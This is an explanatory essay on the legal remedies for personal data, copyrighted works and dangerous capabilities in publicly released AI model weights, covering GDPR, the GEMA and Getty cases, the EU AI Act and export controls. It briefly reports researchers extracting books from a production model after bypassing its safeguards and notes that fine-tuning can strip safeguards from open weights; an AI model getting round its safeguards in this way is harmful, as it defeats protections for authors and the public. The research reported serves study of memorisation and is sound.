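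Claire sends the developer her prompts, and the developer runs them many times. The address comes back every time, so the model has probably memorised it. The conviction appears only in some answers, with a different court each time, which suggests the model is making it up. CNIL mentions false accusations of crime as a harm that can justify an objection, so Claire has a case on both points. But the training data may contain no page about a conviction. In that case, the developer has nothing to delete and can't be sure that retraining would help.

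The developer must reply to Claire within a month. It deletes the page with her address from its training data, adds a filter to its own chat service and tells her that the next version of the model will be trained without the page. It could refuse to retrain the current version because of the cost.

The developer must then take reasonable steps to tell others. It can easily write to the companies that sell access to the model. Those in the EU have duties of their own, so Claire can also ask them directly for a filter. Genmod supplies the names of the 146 descendants. Some of their makers will have abandoned their accounts. Others would have to wait for the corrected model and repeat their own fine-tuning on it, and a hobbyist may not bother. The developer also has to be careful what it writes, because the makers need to know whose data to remove, but anyone who read a public notice naming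 Claire would learn which question to ask the old model.

A hospital in Spain has also downloaded the model to summarise medical records. The hospital is probably a controller, but the developer doesn't know about its copy, and the hospital has no reason to ask the model about a teacher in Lyon. A man who runs the model at home for his own amusement may have no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal and household activities. CNIL considers it an open question how far this exemption covers individuals who contribute to open-source projects.

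A year later, the developer's newest model does not contain Claire's address, and the main services no longer give it out. The old version is still on mirrors and private computers, and in many of the derivatives. For most people in Claire's position this would be a fairly good result, because the most likely harm comes from an employer or neighbour asking a popular chatbot about them. But it is a poor result if Claire is hiding from a violent former partner, because he has a reason to look for an old copy and no one would know that he had used it.

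### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also act without individual requests. The EDPB's opinion states that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful data. If erasing only that data is not possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole training set, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and the regulator may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. The opinion gives no example of a regulator that has ordered the deletion of a model.

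The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has imposed such orders through settlements. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of misleading users about face recognition, and required it to delete models developed with their photos. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Neither company had published its models' weights. A similar order against the developer of an open-weight model could end its official distribution and its hosted service, but the FTC would have no list of the other people who held copies.

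An order could still have some effect on those holders in Europe. According to the EDPB, regulators should ask whether a company deploying someone else's model checked that its developer had trained it lawfully, particularly where a regulator or court has already found an infringement. After a public finding, a company can hardly claim it didn't know, and it may find it harder to justify using the model. This puts pressure on businesses that answer to a regulator, but not on people who use the model privately or anonymously. The order would also lose this effect if the model itself is anonymous, because the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running such a model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

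European regulators disagree about whether an AI model can contain personal information. California's consumer privacy law has stated since January 2025 that such information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. But the law's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, and the law excludes much publicly available information. The right would probably help someone whose chats a company had used for training more than someone whose address came from a web page.

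### The EU's proposed changes

The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the European Commission first proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which information would count as personal only for a holder who could identify the person with means reasonably available to it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that they kept the existing definition but added that pseudonymised data, which lack direct identifiers, would not count as personal for a third party who could not identify the people behind them. This rule might not help the holder of a model that has memorised a name and address together, since anyone who sees the output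 can identify the person.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

The member states' text would also let developers rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or run AI. People would keep the right to object, but would find it harder to win erasure by arguing that the training was unlawful. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would generally put AI companies' commercial interests above people's rights, and that the safeguards mentioned in the text would apply anyway.

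The text is stricter about sensitive data, such as health information. Developers could not deliberately collect such data for training, and if they found that some had ended up in a training set by accident, they would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A developer that only hosts its model could try to comply by filtering the outputs. Publishing the weights would give third parties the data, so the rule might bar a developer from releasing a model in which it had found sensitive data that it could not remove. If it found the data after release, it could still correct its own service and stop distributing the weights, but it could not keep the data from people who already had the weights.

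## What can a copyright holder obtain once weights are public?

A novelist whose book a released model has memorised may be able to win money from the developer, stop it from distributing the weights and get hosting platforms to remove copies. She can't retrieve the copies that strangers keep on their computers. Her position depends largely on whether the weights count as a copy of her book. Courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on that question a week apart in November 2025, and both cases went to appeal.

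### Why it matters whether weights are a copy

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work. A developer may infringe that right when it copies a book into a training set, when training leaves the book's text in the weights, or when the model produces passages for a user. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most about training and a growing number about outputs. They write that courts and litigants had paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025.

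An author can often pursue the developer of a closed model without settling whether the weights contain a copy of the book, because the developer holds the training set and the weights and also produces the outputs. After a release, the developer keeps the training set, users produce outputs on computers that nobody else can see, and only the weights circulate. If the weights contain a copy of the book, everyone who uploads or downloads the file is copying the book, and remedies against infringing copies can apply to the file. If they don't, people are generally free to share the file even if the developer broke the law in training the model. The author then has a claim against the developer over training and perhaps claims against individual users over particular outputs.

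### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers turned off ChatGPT's web search and asked simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. ChatGPT replied with recognisable lyrics, with some changes. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics.

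OpenAI argued that a user can provoke almost any output. To demonstrate this, it gave a model a riddle in thirteen parts whose answers together made up four lines from two of the songs. In its judgment of November 11, 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the Munich Regional Court found that GEMA's few plain questions were nothing like the riddle. It also ruled out coincidence, because the lyrics were too long and complex, and concluded that the models had memorised them.

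The court then had to decide whether memorising a work means copying it. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work through it, directly or with a machine. The Munich court saw no reason to exclude a fixation that consists of probabilities. An MP3 file discards part of a recording and is still a copy, and some JPEG files scatter an image's information throughout the file. OpenAI objected that nobody could locate a given song in the model, but the court did not think this was necessary.

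OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court held that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data but not lyrics that remain in the finished model.

On July 31, 2026, the same court extended this reasoning to music in GEMA's case against Suno, whose service generates songs. Conventus Law, a legal news site, reports that GEMA entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times to get an output resembling one of six songs. The court held that something can be a copy even if it does not produce the work every time. It also held that Suno infringed copyright by offering a model that had memorised the songs, whether or not anyone retrieved them.

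A developer that uploads weights to a hosting platform arguably does the same thing, because it also gives the public access to whatever the model has memorised. But the court relied partly on Suno's control over its own service, and a developer has no such control over downloaded copies. Suno also argued that a copy must be stored in a stable form that someone can address directly. The court considered this condition met when someone has full access to a model's weights, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does.

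Some scholars doubt that memorisation is reproduction. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* questions this step, describing memorisation as a probabilistic encoding that people cannot perceive. But people cannot perceive the music in an MP3 file without a player either. The probabilistic nature of the encoding is a better objection, because an MP3 file plays the same song every time, while Suno's model sometimes needed scores of attempts.

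### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). That left a claim of secondary infringement, which is liability for importing or dealing in infringing goods. UK law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights met this test.

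In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on November 4, 2025, the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article". But it held that an infringing copy must first be a copy, and that a model that has never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs is not one. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty did not claim the weights stored copies of its photographs.

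The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had transcripts of a model reproducing song lyrics, whereas the London court decided its case on the basis that the model contained no photographs. A British novelist who could show that a model had memorised her book would have an argument that Getty did not make.

The High Court judge let Getty appeal, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no decision seems to have followed yet. If Getty wins, a claimant might not have to prove memorisation. It might be enough to show that the developer copied the work to train the model, which is true of nearly everything in a training set.

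A win for Getty would also affect open-weight and closed models differently. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the UK. The web-based version runs on servers abroad, so Stability AI could presumably keep offering it. UK law would then be strictest on the version the developer can no longer withdraw, and future developers would have a reason to host their models instead of releasing them.

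### What the higher courts may decide

OpenAI appealed the GEMA ruling in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The Munich Higher Regional Court has the case and could refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would bind courts in every member state.

The Court of Justice of the European Union already has one case about generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, but it may not decide whether weights are a copy. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its news articles, and two of the four questions the Hungarian court referred concern training. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer those two because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal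 de Justicia* (2026). The dispute is about a chatbot that looks up articles on the web and reuses them in its answers, which Szpunar thinks can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses training anyway, in case the Court disagrees with him. He thinks training involves acts of reproduction, and he considers the trained model as a separate issue. He warns that some of these views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The Court often follows its Advocates General but doesn't have to. It was still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

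US courts have not yet decided whether a model contains copies of works. They have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing derivative of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only if that work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients by July 2026.

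### How much of a book a model keeps

On that test, the answer will vary from book to book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured the memorisation of 50 books in 17 models and showed how much it varies between books.

The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (the words or word fragments a model processes). For each passage, they gave a model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone who has the weights can look up the probability of each of those 50 tokens and multiply them. The researchers therefore did not have to generate thousands of answers and count the matches.

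A model is unlikely to score high on this test by chance. To have an even chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly, it must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, since 0.986 to the 50th power is about one half. A model that had learned only an author's style would not assign nearly such high probabilities throughout the passage.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens, compared with 4.4% for the largest model in Meta's first Llama family. Llama 3.1 70B's figure for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, was only 0.13%. In later tests, the researchers gave the model the opening words of the first Harry Potter chapter and got back nearly the whole book.

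Kadrey is the lead plaintiff in a copyright case against Meta. Under the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, the same file could be a copy of J.K. Rowling's novel but not of his. Authors whose books appear all over the web are the most likely to succeed, because repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely. An author would also need to test each model and each derivative separately.

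Closed models memorise books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing any. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The developers of these models can still filter their outputs or retire them, but Meta can do neither with downloaded copies of Llama 3.1 70B.

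### Orders to stop

GEMA obtained an injunction that forbids OpenAI to reproduce the nine lyrics in its models or in its chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose the extent of its use and the revenue it made, and pay damages. The court did not order OpenAI to destroy or recall anything. OpenAI had already retired one of the two models, GPT-4, from its chatbot in Germany more than six months before the judgment.

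The court accepted that a developer can't easily remove training data from a finished model, according to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*. The article suggests developers could comply by filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining later versions. As with personal data, a filter doesn't help once people run the weights without it. The developer of an open-weight model would probably have to stop distributing the old version and either buy a licence or publish a new version without the lyrics.

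An injunction binds the defendant and people who act on its behalf. The order against OpenAI also forbids the company from having third parties copy for it, but someone who has already downloaded a model and has no connection with its developer isn't copying on the developer's behalf. An author could sue that person separately if she knew who it was.

EU law also lets copyright holders obtain injunctions against intermediaries, the companies whose services other people use to infringe. European courts have used this power to make internet providers block piracy sites. They could in principle order providers to block a site that offers infringing weights, though a determined user can get round such a block.

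A US court that finds infringement does not automatically grant an injunction. The copyright holder must show, among other things, that she faces irreparable harm and that money would not adequately remedy it. The developer could argue that an order against it would achieve little when thousands of copies are already circulating. She could answer that every new download adds to the harm. Her argument seems the better one while most people still download the model from its official page, but weaker once most downloads come from mirrors.

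### Takedown notices

A copyright holder may be able to have a particular copy removed without going to court. Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a platform owes no damages for infringing files that its users store there if, among other conditions, it promptly removes them after a copyright holder sends a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and the infringing file and state that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unlawful.

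A takedown notice is a quick and cheap way to remove a pirated e-book. It is less certain to work for weights, because the platform has to take the author's word that a file full of numbers contains her novel. The uploader can dispute the claim with a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the file after ten to fourteen business days unless the author has gone to court. An uploader who is willing to argue can therefore force her to litigate a question that no US court has settled.

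The copyright holder must also find each copy. A notice to Hugging Face about a developer's page does not cover mirrors or derivatives under other accounts unless she lists them. A file shared over BitTorrent has no host to notify, although she can ask a website to take down its link to the file.

Platforms that ignore a notice now face less risk of liability in American courts. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies tried to hold an internet provider responsible for its subscribers' piracy. The Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe, not merely because it knew that some customers did so. A copyright holder can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

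Hugging Face hosts millions of models with lawful uses, so an author would struggle to show that it intended infringement. The author might still accuse it of infringing directly because, unlike Cox, it stores the files and sends them to people. But US courts have usually held platforms directly liable only when they did more than run an automated system for their users. Platforms will probably still honour most notices, because complying takes little effort and section 512 protects them against direct claims as well. They also remove models for their own reasons, though inconsistently.

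The legal pressure remains stronger in Europe, where a host loses its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and does not act. The Munich court denied Suno this protection because it covers only content that users store. A platform that hosts other people's models has a better claim to the protection, so it has a reason to act on notices to keep it.

### Destruction and recall

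Section 503 of the US Copyright Act also lets a court impound allegedly infringing copies while a case is pending and order their destruction at the end. The section covers "other articles by means of which such copies" may be reproduced as well, a phrase that follows a list of printing plates, moulds and film negatives. An author could therefore argue that a court may order the destruction of weights because they can produce infringing copies, even if they aren't copies themselves. The New York Times sought this remedy in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, asking for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles.

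A judge has discretion over whether to order a model's destruction. If the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and has memorised a few books, the judge may be reluctant to do so, since retraining it without the books, or paying for them, would do less damage. A court could enforce a destruction order against a company that held the only copies, but an order against the developer of an open-weight model would leave the copies hosted by others in place.

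European law goes further on paper. Article 10 of the EU's Enforcement Directive requires member states to let courts order that infringing goods be recalled from the channels of commerce, permanently removed from them, or destroyed, normally at the infringer's expense. The court must consider whether the measure is proportionate to the seriousness of the infringement and take account of third parties' interests.

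Section 98 of the German Copyright Act puts these measures into national law. A copyright holder can demand that an infringer destroy the unlawful copies it owns or possesses and recall those it has distributed. Both claims fail if the measure would be disproportionate. The section also exempts separable lawful parts of a copy, such as the other pages of a book that contains an infringing photograph. A developer has no simple way to separate a song from the rest of a model. If the Munich court is right that the lyrics are spread throughout the weights, GEMA could argue that the exemption does not apply, which would leave proportionality as the developer's main defence.

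A recall works fairly well for printed books. The publisher knows which shops it supplied, so it can write to them and take back the unsold stock. It does not try to retrieve copies that readers have bought, because those copies are no longer in the channels of commerce. For weights, the closest equivalent to the shops is the hosting platforms and companies that sell access to the model, and a developer could write to all of them. Someone who downloaded the model for private use is in the same position as a reader who has bought the book. A recall also requires the infringer to make a serious effort to get copies back, but it does not guarantee that the recipients will cooperate.

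It is also unclear whether a download counts as "goods". Legislators drafted these provisions with physical products in mind, and a court might prefer to reach the same result through an injunction.

### Can someone infringe just by downloading weights?

If weights contain a copy of a novel, downloading them makes another copy. In the United States, a person can infringe copyright without knowing it, so a downloader's ignorance would not be a complete defence. It could, however, lead a court to reduce the damages to as little as 200 dollars per work. The downloader might also argue fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. A researcher studying memorisation would have a good argument, and a better one than a company that deployed the model to write fiction in competition with the novelist.

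German law allows individuals, but not businesses, to make copies for private use unless the source is obviously unlawful. Until now, a hobbyist who downloaded a well-known model from its developer's page could hardly have thought the source obviously unlawful. That might change if a court gave a final judgment against that model. The UK has no general right to make private copies, but secondary infringement there depends on whether a person knew or had reason to believe that an article was an infringing copy. A British company that kept using a model after such a judgment would be more exposed to liability than one that had deleted it.

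In both GEMA cases, the court held the company behind the service responsible for infringing outputs, reasoning that a user who asks a simple question does not control what comes out. When someone runs a model at home, no company provides the service, and a court might well treat that person as the one who makes the copy, since they both type the prompt and supply the computer. A firm that sells access to someone else's open-weight model is an intermediate case, because it runs the service but did not choose the training data.

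Few authors would sue individual downloaders even if they could identify them. American record companies sued tens of thousands of people for sharing music files in the 2000s, but the lawsuits failed to stop file sharing and the companies largely gave up in 2008. People who use BitTorrent are easier to trace than those who download from a website, because the network shows their internet addresses to other users while they share a file. But someone who only keeps a model on a hard drive leaves no public trace. Claims against downloaders are therefore likely to matter mainly to companies, which have lawyers to warn them and enough money to be worth suing.

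### Payment instead of removal

A copyright holder can claim damages without finding every copy of the model. In the United States, an author who registered her copyright in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The court awards one sum per work however many copies the defendant made, so she doesn't have to prove how often people downloaded the model. In Germany, she can claim what a licence would have cost or the infringer's profits, but profits are hard to calculate for a model the developer gave away.

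In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, the largest payment so far, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. The settlement covered about 482,000 works, at roughly 3,000 dollars each. Damages at the legal minimum of 750 dollars per work would have totalled about 360 million dollars, and damages at the maximum for wilful infringement would have exceeded 70 billion.

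Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded from two online libraries, and its copies. It did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The authors gave up their claims over past conduct but kept any claims about what the models produce. Anthropic's models are closed, so the company could have withdrawn them if the settlement had required it. The authors took money even though withdrawal was possible, which suggests that many copyright holders would accept payment for models that can't be withdrawn.

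In a similar settlement over an open-weight model, the parties would also have to negotiate whether to cover people who had downloaded the weights. If the developer paid only for its own infringement, those people could still be infringing. The authors could agree to license them as well, presumably for a higher price. That licence would make the downloaded copies lawful without anyone having to find them.

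Under section 100 of the German Copyright Act, an infringer who was not at fault can avoid an injunction or a destruction order by paying compensation, even without the copyright holder's agreement. This applies only if compliance would cause the infringer disproportionate harm and the copyright holder can reasonably be expected to accept money. Once the infringer pays, the law treats the copyright holder as having consented to normal use of the work. Few AI developers are likely to qualify, because memorisation is so well documented that they could hardly claim to be without fault.

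When tape recorders let people copy music at home, where nobody could police it, Germany introduced a levy on the machines in 1965 and distributed the proceeds to copyright holders. Many EU countries now pair a right to make private copies with such levies. A legislature could do the same for AI models. In the Suno case, the Munich court cited the absence of any payment as a reason not to extend the text and data mining exception to memorised songs.

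Money is reasonable compensation for an author who wanted to sell her work. It is much less adequate for someone who never meant to publish, such as the writer of private letters that ended up on the web and then in a training set. She may have a copyright in the letters and a privacy claim, but neither would let her retrieve the letters from people who have already downloaded the model.

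## What can safety law do about dangerous capabilities in public weights?

Safety law has the most power over a model before its developer publishes the weights, when a regulator can still tell one company to wait. After publication, authorities can order the developer to stop distributing the model and press other companies to stop hosting it. They can do little about someone who already has a copy and wants to misuse it. The UK has therefore passed a law that punishes people for making, supplying or possessing one kind of model.

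### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. According to the definitions in *Article 93 Power to request measures*, Springlex's online reprint of the Act, the rules also cover free models that developers supply as part of a commercial activity. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

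Developers of open-source models don't have to supply the documentation and information or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and publish its weights and a description of its architecture and use. This makes public much of what the Act would otherwise require, but it reveals little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory.

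The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add models below that figure. According to the Act's preamble, openness alone is not enough to exempt such a model. Publishing a model's details helps other companies use it properly, but doesn't make it less dangerous.

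A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to the preamble, this notice is especially valuable for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

The EU threshold can miss important models. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token. DeepSeek-V3, on which the company built R1, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the threshold, so DeepSeek-V3 would not face the stricter rules unless the Commission designated it.

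### Duties before release

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks it could create. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These last two duties lose much of their effect after an open release, because the developer can't see what people do with their own copies and anyone can download the model freely.

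The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Mistral AI signed while Meta refused. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that because misuse of open weights is hard to monitor, the code steers their developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the model.

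The code also expects safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. That is demanding for open weights if Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Read strictly, it would mean that a developer should not publish a model that would be unacceptably dangerous without its safeguards. The code lists initially withholding the weights as one possible measure, but the Act does not require anyone to get the Commission's approval before publishing.

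In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer must publish a report on such a model before or when deploying it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so the law covers the release of weights. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but it can't block a release or order a recall.

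An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. After open-source developers objected, legislators limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act also became milder. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

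A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month.

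Early access could be particularly useful for open weights, because a problem that testers find after release can no longer be corrected in every copy. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models before release, sometimes with their safeguards removed. Testing without safeguards is the relevant test for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards themselves. The article points out that no published standard links particular findings to particular restrictions. A developer therefore cannot know in advance which results should stop it from publishing the weights.

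### Export controls and published weights

Export controls, which limit what people may send abroad, can cover files as well as machines. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted "published" weights, including those of many open-weight models, depending on their licences (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025). According to a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of unlicensed publication outweighed the risks at that time.

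The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The EU's code contains a similar exemption from its security measures. Guarding a model achieves little when a better one is free to download. But these exemptions also let a company in one country remove legal protection from closed models in another by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

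In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Biden rule and told officials not to enforce it. A year later, it used other export powers against Anthropic's two closed models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. It says giving a foreigner access to the weights probably would count. If so, US export law applies more clearly to weights than to hosted services, but it largely stops applying to weights once a developer publishes them.

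The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption for published material. It has already done so for certain files that let machines make gun parts, which remain subject to export controls even after someone posts them online. An earlier dispute over such files suggests that narrowing the exemption might achieve little. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a printable pistol. By then people had downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and file-sharing sites continued to offer them.

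China has proposed controls with a similar exemption. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

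Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so even a simple licensing step in China could affect more major releases than an American one. The effect will depend largely on which models the final list covers, and the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

### The First Amendment objection

An American law against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting it online counted as exporting it. A law professor who wanted to put such software on his website sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

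People can read source code but not model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An opposing article in Lawfare contends that language models are pure speech because they model expressive activity. On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government must show a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than necessary.

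Rozenshtein's distinction seems more persuasive, though a court might still protect researchers who publish weights to share their results. Even then, a restriction could still be upheld. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order concerned what the program did rather than what it expressed.

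Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The irreversibility of releasing model weights could help the government prove that damage would be irreparable, but it would still have to prove that the damage was likely.

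Once information has been published, the government loses most of its reason to block publication. In March 1979, it obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case that September after a newspaper published much of the same information.

Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. For film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A licensing system for weights could copy those safeguards and still have time for safety tests if developers submitted their models early enough.

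### What a recall order could mean

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Commission may also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can normally request access to a model for such an evaluation, but anyone can download an open-weight model.

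These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act before then, but the official text as of July 27 shows no change to Article 93. Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Act defines the recall of an AI system, such as a chatbot built on a model, as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. It doesn't define the recall of a model. If the same meaning applies, a developer could comply by making a serious attempt at recall, even if most copies survived.

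In a safety recall, the developer would contact the same hosts as in a copyright recall and also warn users of the danger. A company that recalls a faulty heater can expect customers to cooperate because they don't want a fire, but someone who keeps a model because it writes malware wants the capability that prompted the recall. A detailed warning might also attract people who had never heard of the model, as happened in a milder way when Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2.

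The Commission can send these requests only to a model's provider, usually its developer. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most people who fine-tune models use far less, and a platform such as Hugging Face is not the provider of the models that others upload. The Commission would have to rely on other laws or voluntary cooperation to get these people and platforms to remove copies.

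A request could achieve much more if it came before the weights were public. A developer could fully comply with a request from the Commission to withhold the weights of a model that was still only a hosted service, as Kimi K3 was for over a week. A week or two is probably too short to evaluate a model of that size, but the Commission could start before launch if it knew about the model from the earlier notification. Article 93 also allows the Commission to make binding any commitments that a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, which could include withholding the weights until outside testers had finished.

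### Acting on hardware, hosts and imports

Export controls may still have some use after publication, according to Khawam, "but only at the right chokepoints". Hardware is one possible chokepoint, because the full version of Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised chips and the US already restricts exports of the most advanced ones. These restrictions can make it harder for a foreign company or army to run a large model at scale. They do little to limit the use of small models that run on personal computers, or to stop Americans from renting hardware in the US.

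Governments could also require companies that sell access to models to check their customers or to stop offering a particular model. This would matter most for the largest models.

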